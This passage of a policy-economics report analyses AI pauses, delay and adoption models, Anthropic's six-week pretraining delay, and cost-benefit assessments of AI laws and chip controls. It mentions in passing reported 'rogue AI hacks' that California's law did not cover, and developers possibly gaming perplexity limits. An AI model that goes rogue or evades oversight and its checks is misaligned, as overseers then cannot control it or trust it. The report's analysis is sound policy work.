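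A temporary ban might also never end. A 5 per cent chance of that would add about $160 billion to the expected cost, more than the year's delay would. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that a pause would break the momentum of investment and probably bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress. KatjaGrace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people will not forget such a useful technology. Grace's view seems more plausible, since even wolajacy expects chips to keep improving through a slump, which would make a restart cheaper every year. A ten-year slump would still cost about $850 billion in this example.

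### Growth against the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when people should stop using a technology that could make them rich or kill them all. The paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, a year before Jones's estimate of what to spend on reducing the risk. In its first model, AI raises income by a rate g for each year of use and carries a yearly chance δ of human extinction. After T years,

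income = today's income × e^(gT)

chance of survival = e^(−δT)

Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v ≤ g

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at about $250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6. If AI raises income by 10 per cent a year and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, the first year costs 6 per cent of consumption and gains 10 per cent, so people should start. If the risk is 2 per cent, the first year costs 12 per cent and they should never start. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration.

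As people grow richer, v rises, because life becomes more pleasant and an extra dollar matters less. With a 1 per cent risk, people should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra income loses its value, which economists measure with γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being has a ceiling.

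| γ | Best length of use | Income multiplies by | Chance of extinction along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.27 | 2% |

In this model, whether a one-in-three chance of extinction is worth accepting depends on γ, which nobody can observe directly. Jones points out that much of the economics literature uses values of γ above 1. Extra income is worth more to the poor, so Jones expects them to accept larger gambles than the rich would.

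In a second model, the risk comes only once, when people adopt the AI. They should adopt it if the risk is below a cutoff:

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI ÷ welfare with AI, if everyone survives)

Without AI, income grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, income grows by 10 per cent or becomes unlimited at once. AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cutoffs are:

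| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited income | Unlimited income and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited income barely raises the acceptable risk of extinction, because well-being is already close to its ceiling. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk to more than 25 per cent, because an extra year of life is worth as much as a year lost to extinction. Discounting the future less widens the gap between these two cases. With γ at 2 and unlimited income, Jones's lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lifespans don't change, because the future lost to extinction counts for more, but raises it from 30 to 91 per cent if lifespans double.

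A regulator should count only the cures that depend on the risky AI. If smaller models that nobody wants to restrict could find most of the same cures, the relevant cutoff is close to 5 per cent rather than 29.

The second model also gives a rough estimate of the harm from delay. If AI would halve a yearly death rate of 1 per cent, each year of delay means that 0.5 per cent of the population die who would otherwise have survived that year. If only deaths count, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point. The true threshold may be lower, since most people who die in any given year are old and might gain fewer years than average.

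Jones leaves delay out of the model but says waiting may be best if safety work can lower the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds the option to pause, and its results, corrected in August 2025 for a coding error, show that pausing is best in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower every cutoff.

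### Waiting to learn, or using AI to learn

A government can also permit AI in some parts of the economy before others. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman 2024), a new technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. A sector should adopt it when

this year's gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × all later losses

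The case for going slowly depends on irreversibility. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, the right-hand side would be zero, and each should adopt the new one as soon as it was better.

It also depends on learning about the risk. In their example, the chance that the technology is disastrous starts at 20 per cent. If it is disastrous, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, so each year without one lowers the chance. By their formula, it falls to about 13 per cent after ten years, 8 per cent after 20 and 3 per cent after 40. The example also assumes that, in a disaster, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and yearly damage would be one to five times what a sector produces. On these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

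Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth from a new technology can justify adopting it more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth raises the possible loss. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. If the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

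Companies will adopt a new technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage it causes. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each use according to its expected harm to others, or barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date while the rest choose freely. An authority could do something similar with compute, for instance by permitting large clusters for drug research and delaying their use to control power stations. It would need monitoring good enough to tell the two uses apart.

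*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes an earlier model's assumption that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. Under learning by doing, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of the economy that uses it, from zero under a ban to 100% under full use.

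Gans's model has two periods. Let b be the benefit in each, d the damage if AI is harmful, and β the weight on the second period. If officials can withdraw AI later, they should permit full use when

chance of harm ≤ (1 + β) × b / (d + β × b)

(Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but its equation for expected welfare gives a plus.) With a benefit of $10 billion, damage of $40 billion and β at 0.9, officials should permit AI up to a 39 per cent chance of harm. Without learning, the limit would be 25 per cent, so between 25 and 39 per cent they should accept an expected loss now for what they will learn. If they cannot withdraw AI, full use is best only up to 15 per cent. Above that they should permit partial use, and none once the chance of harm is high enough.

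The two papers differ on speed mainly because society can learn by waiting in one but not in the other. Both find that irreversibility is a reason for caution. Which assumption fits depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and lost jobs as harms that are hard to assess without real use. By contrast, testers can find out whether a model helps people make a pathogen before the model is released, and the first evidence from real use might be an outbreak. Gans mostly sets catastrophic risks aside. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may both teach society something and raise the risk.

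A small release can provide some of the learning at less risk than a full release. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) favors small-scale experiments over a pause. In other work, Gans finds that holding companies liable after harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. This is unlikely to be true for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, because the company could not pay for all the damage.

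### A worked example

Suppose an AI activity is worth $10 billion a year for ten years, with no discounting. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it also does $40 billion of damage each year it continues. Officials make one decision now and another a year later. By the second decision they will know whether the activity is dangerous, through tests if they held it back or through monitoring if they permitted it at any scale.

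In the reversible case, officials can end the activity and its damage at any time, as they might with a model that runs only in data centres they can inspect. In the irreversible case, whatever they permit continues for the full ten years, as it might if a developer published a model's weights. The table shows expected net benefits in billions of dollars.

| Choice now | Reversible | Irreversible |
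|---|---|---|
| Permit fully | 74 | 20 |
| Permit a tenth, monitor, then decide | 72.2 | 66.8 |
| Hold back for a year, test, then decide | 72 | 72 |
| Prohibit for ten years | 0 | 0 |

Permitting the activity brings an expected $2 billion in the first year. If it proves safe, which has an 80 per cent chance, the other nine years bring $90 billion, which adds $72 billion in expectation. In the reversible case, officials stop the activity after one year if it proves dangerous, so the expected total is $74 billion. In the irreversible case, they cannot stop it, and the risk of nine more years of net damage reduces the expected total by $54 billion, to $20 billion.

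Waiting a year costs $2 billion if the activity is reversible and gains $52 billion if it is not. Officials who are unsure should therefore wait if they think the chance that it is irreversible is more than about 4 per cent.

The result changes if the tests reveal nothing. Waiting a year and then fully permitting the activity yields $66 billion in the reversible case and $18 billion in the irreversible case, both worse than permitting it at the start. When the activity is irreversible, a monitored trial is much better than waiting.

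The trial's value depends on how much it reveals. If a trial covering a tenth of the market has only a 10 per cent chance of exposing a danger, as Gans assumes, it is worth about $23 billion in the irreversible case. Under this assumption, the best trial would cover about half the market and be worth $32.5 billion. Monitoring that made the small trial fully informative would raise its value to $66.8 billion. Monitoring would therefore be worth up to $34 billion, the gain over the best trial without it. This gain is again the value of information, but monitoring also lets officials learn from a much smaller release.

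In the irreversible case, prohibiting the activity for all ten years is best if officials can learn nothing and the chance of danger is above 25 per cent. Otherwise, a ten-year ban stops them from permitting the activity once they know it is safe. The example does not fit a danger that could kill everyone in the first year, because officials could not then make a second decision. For such a danger, they have to learn from tests before they permit anything.

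Officials also need legal authority to delay a model while they learn more about it. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if the harm was foreseeable and imminent, which leaves little room for such a delay. *Radical Optionality* warns that governments may lock in poorly designed rules if they act too early and may lose the chance to govern if they act too late. An expiry date makes an early restriction easier to undo.

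### When the activity moves to a rival

A restriction may also move the dangerous work to a company or country that it does not cover. The first country then loses the benefit, and everyone still faces the risk. An analyst can include this with

risk removed = risk of the restricted work − share that moves × risk of the same work at the rival

Suppose a project would earn a country $4 billion and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a worldwide loss of $1 trillion. Prohibiting it removes an expected loss of $10 billion, for a net benefit of $6 billion if nobody else does the work. With displacement, the net benefit in billions of dollars is:

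| Share of the work that moves | Rival's risk is 1% | Rival's risk is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Half | 1 | −4 |
| All | −4 | −14 |

If the rival is twice as likely to cause a disaster, the prohibition removes no risk once half the work has moved to it. Counting benefits worldwide would add back whatever the rival earned, but the risk would be the same.

The baseline should account for the displacement of work to rivals. The analyst should name the likely rivals, estimate how soon they would do the same work without the restriction and how much sooner with it, and compare their safety practices. If nobody knows what share of the work would move, the analyst can report the share at which the restriction's net benefit falls to zero. In the example, that share is 60 per cent for an equally careful rival and 30 per cent for the careless one.

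The share of restricted work that moves to rivals depends heavily on the restriction. Customers can leave a restricted cloud provider in a day, but a rival that wants to train a very large model needs thousands of chips and may have trouble buying them. A rule that covers every American developer prevents work from moving between them, so it can move only to foreign rivals, and a worldwide halt would aim to leave no rivals. A leader can also delay without being overtaken if the delay is shorter than its lead, although the lead will shrink. Rivals may also follow a restriction instead of exploiting it. The share that moves is then negative, and the restriction removes more risk than the restricted work posed.

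### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model from November until January, a delay of at least six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He still wants developers to slow down enough to manage the risks.

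Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models because it first wanted a higher standard of security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The time was mainly for better protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

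The delay has drawbacks. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the delay to have much less effect on the arrival of dangerous AI. Their model gives a median postponement of only two to three days, which they think is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They also modelled Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would bar a company from using a new leading model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*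 (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive.

| Measure | Forecast by | What arrives later | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pre-training delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
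| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The pre-training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. The waits have a larger effect because Lifland assumes companies repeat them for each new model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) still considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers can keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly less capable than the new one.

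The six-week delay would be worth almost nothing if later arrival were its only benefit, because at a 3 per cent discount rate, postponing a disaster by two and a half days lowers its present cost by about 0.02 per cent. But Anthropic's stated aim was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, and an estimate of arrival dates does not measure either. The same capabilities could arrive two days later and be much less likely to cause a disaster.

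Break-even analysis shows how much a delay must reduce the risk of disaster to justify its cost. Suppose the next generation of AI is worth $100 billion a year to the public. If the public gets those benefits six weeks late, the delay costs $11.5 billion and must lower the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by about 1.2 percentage points to break even. If rivals and older models fill the gap, so that the public effectively waits only two and a half days, the delay costs about $0.7 billion and must lower the chance by 0.07 of a percentage point. The second estimate seems closer for the public, since several companies sell similar models. Anthropic itself may lose much more, because its customers can move to those companies.

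The two-to-three-day estimate also doesn't account for how careful the first developer to reach dangerous capabilities will be. In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley imagines an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. On those numbers, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone and letting a rival get there first. The argument is much weaker against stopping for six weeks, which would probably leave Anthropic close to the front. It also depends on the 20-point gap, which a company's supporters have strong reasons to overestimate.

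Amodei hopes rivals will follow, and argues that Anthropic's practices have spread before because job candidates and customers came to expect them. The delay could reduce risk at several companies if rivals copy the higher standard, but some of the benefit would disappear if they just use the six weeks to catch up, and it is too early to tell which they will do.

Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Lifland doubts that short delays can make the risk very small. Lifland argues that doing so would take many years of slower development, far longer than the lead allows, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. On either view, the lead is long enough for a six-week delay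 but not for a delay of several years.

A delay can end on a fixed date or when developers meet a condition. Amodei prefers to block the training or use of new models until safeguards catch up, because developers then have a reason to build the safeguards. Lifland would rather cap the compute companies use for AI research, since people will dispute whether a model is safe enough while the science is weak. OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested common limits on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, until researchers can understand and monitor AI better. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such limits would help but prefer other measures. They worry, among other things, that developers could game a perplexity limit, though less easily than a written argument that a model is safe.

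In the worked example, waiting was worthwhile only when officials learned something they could act on. A delay that ends when a condition is met serves that purpose better than one that ends on a set date, provided somebody independent can check the condition. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, wonders whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pre-training and would use the time and compute for post-training anyway. Outside evaluators could help settle that. Johnson reports that Anthropic has given several of them, including the testing organisation METR, access similar to its employees'. If they recorded how the company used its compute during the six-week delay, and tested its security in November and again in January, the public would have some evidence of what the delay achieved.

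## How AI laws and chip controls have been assessed

Governments have passed AI laws and restricted AI chips, mostly without fully comparing their costs and benefits. American agencies are supposed to make this comparison, as the White House restated in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025). A full assessment would cover the baseline, alternatives, costs, benefits, uncertainty and the value of each extension, and set a date for checking the results. In practice, officials have focused on costs, sometimes only the government's own.

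### The EU's AI Act

The most thorough assessment is the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (April 2021), which accompanied the proposed AI Act. It set a baseline and compared five options: a voluntary label, separate rules for particular sectors, mandatory requirements for high-risk uses such as hiring, the same requirements plus voluntary codes for other uses, and mandatory requirements for every use.

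The European Commission chose the fourth option because it gave "proportionate safeguards" at the lowest administrative and compliance cost, which does not mean it had the greatest net benefit. A voluntary label would have cost less, so the choice depended on how much harm the mandatory rules would prevent. The study behind the cost figures did not estimate this. According to the UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, the study calculated only total compliance costs, which do not show whether small firms bear a disproportionate share, whether companies pass the costs on to consumers, or whether the rules increase trust in AI.

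Critics mostly objected to the costs. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) used the Commission's own study to estimate the burden, leaving out harder-to-measure losses such as deterred investment. It put the cost to a small business at up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, mostly for a quality management system, the set of procedures a company uses to check its own products. CEPS (2021), a think tank that worked on the Commission's study, replied that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, but only a company without one would pay the full amount.

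The dispute is about the baseline. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left the systems out because most companies making AI already had them. Staff should have estimated how many companies lacked a system and counted the cost to those companies as a cost of the Act.

The share of AI that counts as high-risk matters just as much. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss 2022) that the definition covered much more than the assessment's figure of 10 per cent, and asked for a substitute assessment. The table shows the set-up cost for 1,000 hypothetical AI companies, at CEPS's upper figure of €330,000 each.

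| Share of companies with high-risk products | Four-fifths already have a quality system | None has one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €6.6 million | €33 million |
| 30% | €19.8 million | €99 million |

The two assumptions together change the cost fifteenfold. A survey of a few hundred companies could have narrowed both.

All five options in the 2021 assessment concerned what people use AI for. None set duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, or used training compute to decide which models to cover. Negotiators added rules that did both in 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models famous. The assessment therefore provides no evidence for setting the compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP rather than 10^24 or 10^26. Under a 2016 agreement between the EU institutions, the Parliament and the Council decide for themselves whether it is appropriate and necessary to assess their own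 substantial amendments.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package to simplify the EU's digital laws, including a delay of up to 16 months to the AI Act's high-risk rules. It said the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. That figure includes savings from changes to data and cybersecurity law, and it doesn't account for any harm the high-risk rules would have prevented during the delay.

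### California and New York

California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier models, received a much less thorough assessment. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) estimated the bill's cost to the state. The Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that on eight staff and outside consultants. Planning a public computing cluster, a separate part of the bill, would cost another $2.5 million. The committee did not estimate what developers would pay or what harm the bill would prevent.

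An appropriations committee's job is to protect the state budget, so it is not to blame for leaving out developers' costs. But the omission matters because those costs are probably larger than the state's. If ten developers each spent $2 million a year on compliance (an invented figure), the law would cost $22 million a year, including the state's share. It would break even by preventing one $1 billion disaster about every 45 years, which seems achievable. A legislator could have done that calculation with even a rough estimate of developers' costs.

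On costs, supporters of the bill called its requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", in a letter quoted by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The same dispute over the baseline arose in the EU, where the other side made this argument. If developers already publish safety plans and test their models, a law requiring them to do so costs little and also changes little. Its main benefit is then to stop companies from quietly abandoning their promises when competition gets harder.

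The committee's estimate was also out of date by the time the bill passed. Legislators rewrote it on 5 September 2025, and LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that both houses approved the new version about a week later. The changes were substantial:

| | July version, which the committee costed | September version, which passed |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
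| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Developer publishes its assessments | Developer sends summaries to the state |
| Who updates the definitions | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The Senate's analysts described the amended bill but repeated the cost estimate for the earlier version. That estimate still included the Department of Justice's costs for reviewing incident reports, although the job had moved to another office, and it left out that office's costs. These sums are small, but the lost benefits may be significant. Without audits, officials are less likely to find out that a developer has ignored its own safety plan, and nobody estimated how much less likely. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law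 Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments also narrowed which whistleblowers the law protects. This probably saved developers very little, and it excluded some of the people most likely to notice a problem.

The law has been in force since January 2026, and the first evidence is mixed. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken the law with its Astra models. According to the group, OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. The accusation shows one benefit of making developers publish their plans, which is that outsiders can check whether they follow them. But that benefit depends on what happens after an accusation, and a penalty of $1 million is 0.2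 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company under the strictest rules, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law also did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI wanted the law "amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). A regulated company that asks for more regulation can probably tolerate its own compliance costs, but smaller rivals may be less able to.

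Better evidence should be available soon. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must advise on the law's definitions, but neither agency has to measure costs. The state could at the same time ask developers how many hours they spend on compliance, and record how often an incident report led a developer or an official to change something. The legislature could then do some of the analysis it skipped in 2025.

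*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) points out that California's choices matter beyond the state. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes California's law, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer that complies with California's law has already written a safety framework and hired people to report incidents. Because New York's law now uses much of California's language, a cost-benefit analysis of the RAISE Act should count only the compliance costs it adds, perhaps those of a second set of filings and answering another regulator's questions.

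When a second state's law largely repeats the first, it adds less benefit as well as less cost. If compliance costs a developer $2 million a year in California and another $200,000 in New York, New York's law needs to add at least $200,000 a year in benefits to be worthwhile. It might do so if New York's officials act on a report that California's overlook, or if California repeals its law. Adding up separate estimates for each state would count the same safety framework more than once.

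### The AI Diffusion Rule

Export controls have larger economic effects than the state laws but have received less published analysis. In January, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world and also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

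The rule divided the world into three groups. Companies in 18 allied places, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. The strict existing controls on China and other arms-embargoed countries did not change. Buyers everywhere else could get small quantities without a licence. They needed a licence for larger quantities, which counted towards a national limit for 2025 to 2027 equal to roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that gave the United States suitable assurances could have its limit doubled, and companies that passed a security review could obtain many more chips outside the limit.

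The bureau reasoned that chips and model weights sent abroad might be stolen or diverted to hostile governments, but that foreign buyers would find uses for AI that American firms would miss, and that American developers needed some data centres overseas. The three groups reflect that balance. Small orders and low-risk countries, where controls would prevent the least harm, faced the lightest rules. That is the right way to think about marginal benefits, but the bureau published no figures showing why a country's limit should be 50,000 chips rather than 20,000 or 200,000.

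The bureau designated the rule "significant", but the notice's section on rulemaking requirements gives no dollar figure for costs or benefits. In that section, the bureau estimated only the paperwork, at 800 extra submissions on forms that take from under a minute to an hour and a half each. Even if every submission involved all four forms listed, they would take about 1,650 hours in total and cost less than $200,000 at the $118 an hour the bureau used for managers in its cloud proposal.

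Lost sales could cost far more. Suppose a country wants 80,000 H100s and the rule limits it to 50,000. At $30,000 a chip and a profit of half the price, the seller loses $450 million, more than 2,000 times the cost of the paperwork. Buyers also lose whatever the chips were worth to them above the price. But if chips are scarce, the seller can sell the other 30,000 to a different customer and loses almost nothing. The cost of the rule therefore depended heavily on a forecast of chip supply, which is the kind of baseline an assessment is meant to provide. The benefit depended on how many of those 30,000 chips would have reached a hostile government and how much harm that government would have done with them.

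Industry and the EU objected to the AI diffusion rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's record (2025) lists 67 public comments. In mid-May 2025, days before companies had to comply and before the comment period closed, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department called the policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said it wanted to keep the United States at the forefront of AI.

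Those reasons do not include an estimate of what the country would gain or risk by dropping the rule. It was easier to drop the rule without one in May because the Biden administration had published no figures in January. If it had published figures on the rule's benefits, the new administration would have had to explain why they were wrong or no longer mattered.

After a request from Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) concludes that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before the policy took effect. Commerce had argued that the announcement was only a first step. The Diffusion Rule was still in the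 Code of Federal Regulations in May 2026, a year after officials stopped enforcing it.

A formal replacement had also stalled. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that the bureau sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. Whoever assesses the next version will have to choose a baseline, because repeal would save companies a great deal compared with the regulation as written but almost nothing compared with what they actually have to do. An honest assessment would include both comparisons and would not count savings companies have had since 2025 as a benefit of repeal.

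### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would target smuggling more directly. It would have the bureau require exporters to add security measures to the supply chain for advanced chips, which could include location trackers, audits or legal attestations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). At the end of June, a House member filed similar text as an amendment to another bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

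The Congressional Budget Office estimates how bills affect the federal budget. Its *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, published in May 2026, projects that the bureau would need ten more staff at $240,000 each, or about $12 million in total from 2026 to 2031. That total leaves out nearly everything that chip companies would spend.

The omission comes from the legal definition of a "mandate". CBO must report when a bill imposes a mandate that would cost private companies more than $214 million a year. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence and are not entitled to one, so a new licence condition does not count as a mandate, whatever it costs. The only mandate CBO counted was a requirement for some unlicensed companies to answer questions, and it expected the cost to fall below the threshold. If exporters shipped 5 million chips a year, security measures costing $43 per chip would exceed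 that threshold. In the earlier example, a monitoring device that slowed a chip by 1 per cent cost the buyer about $300.

CBO did not estimate the bill's benefits, which is not its job. The bill's sponsors described some in a substitute text from July 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025). They expected better compliance and more smuggling caught, and hoped the United States could then relax its controls and send larger shipments to more partners. Relaxing controls in this way could be the largest benefit. A government that can check where chips are may not need to limit how many a country can buy, so an assessment should compare chip tracking with the restrictions it might replace as well as with doing nothing.

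Cost-effectiveness analysis gives a first idea of whether tracking chips is worthwhile. As an invented example, suppose tracking costs $50 a chip on 5 million chips, smugglers take 100,000 chips a year, and tracking stops half of them. Including the bureau's staff, the cost is about $5,000 for each chip kept from smugglers. If tracking stops only one smuggled chip in 20, the cost rises to about $50,000, which is more than the chip's price. The most important input is the share of smuggled chips stopped, which depends on how easily smugglers can disable the tracking device. Every competent smuggler will disable it if doing so costs $100 on a chip worth $30,000.

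A version of the bill filed with the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) in August 2025 would have ordered the Commerce Secretary to study how vulnerable each measure was to tampering and what tampering at scale would cost. The Secretary would have had up to a year after the bill became law to report, and the June 2026 text allows 210 days. Doing the study before passing the law would cost little and might change which measures Congress required. If members think smuggling is too urgent to wait, they could pass the law now and let each measure take effect only when tests show that disabling it costs more than a set amount.

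### How major choices escape analysis

The bureau did not have to consult the public before issuing the Diffusion Rule, because export-control law exempts such rules from the usual notice and comment. Agencies must analyse a rule's effects on small firms only when they are required to give notice, so the bureau did not prepare that analysis.

Defenders of the exemption argue that chip controls need speed and secrecy. If officials announced a chip limit six months ahead, buyers could stockpile chips before it took effect. Publishing an estimate of what a foreign army could do with 50,000 chips, or revealing which smuggling routes officials know about, would help the people the rule is meant to stop. Some security benefits are also hard to value in money, and a forced guess might mislead ministers and judges more than a plain description would.

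These are good arguments for skipping a public debate beforehand, but much weaker ones for publishing no analysis at all. The bureau worked on the Diffusion Rule for about a year and then gave companies four months to comply, so it had time to estimate lost sales. Chip companies' costs are not military secrets, so officials could publish them with a break-even figure. They could keep the security estimates in a classified annex and have cleared reviewers elsewhere in government check them.

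A government that urgently needs a rule can issue it first and analyse it afterwards. Suppose a chip control prevents $400 million of harm a year and a proper assessment takes three months. Waiting for the assessment would allow $100 million of harm, which is worthwhile only if the assessment improves the rule by more than that. If officials issue the control immediately and publish the assessment three months later, they prevent that harm and can still correct any mistakes they find. The main danger is that officials never do the assessment once the rule is in force. An expiry date would help, because they would have to produce the assessment to renew the rule.

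Late amendments need a different remedy, since they usually escape analysis by accident. The EU's rules for general-purpose models and California's September rewrite both came after the main assessment, and neither legislature had to update it. A full new study would take too long in the last week of a session, but a short note of about two pages would be feasible. In California, it could have listed the provisions that changed, assigned the cost of handling incident reports to the right office, and included the effects of dropping audits, which would save developers money and make violations harder to find.

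The table compares these assessments with the two American monitoring proposals of 2024. A question mark means that the point could not be determined from the documents named above. The assessments are weakest in the column on extensions, where none of the American ones that can be judged quantifies what a wider or narrower rule would add.

| Rule or bill | Baseline | Alternatives | Costs | Benefits | Uncertainty | Value of each extension | Later review |
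|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | Yes | Five options | Compliance costs | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | ? | Not among the 2021 options | ? | ? | ? | ? | Commission can change the threshold |
| California SB 53 | No | No | State's costs only | In words | Some costs marked unknown | No | Yearly from 2027 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | In words | In words | Paperwork only | In words | No | Three groups of countries, no figures | Yearly for chip limits |
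| Chip Security Act | Current law | No | Federal costs, few private ones | In words, from sponsors | No | No | Report to Congress |
| Cloud customer rule, 2024 | Partly | Partly | $0.3 million to $172 million a year | In words | Wide range | No | ? |
| Large-model reporting rule, 2024 | ? | ? | 5,000 hours a year | ? | Zero to 15 companies | ? | Threshold updates planned |

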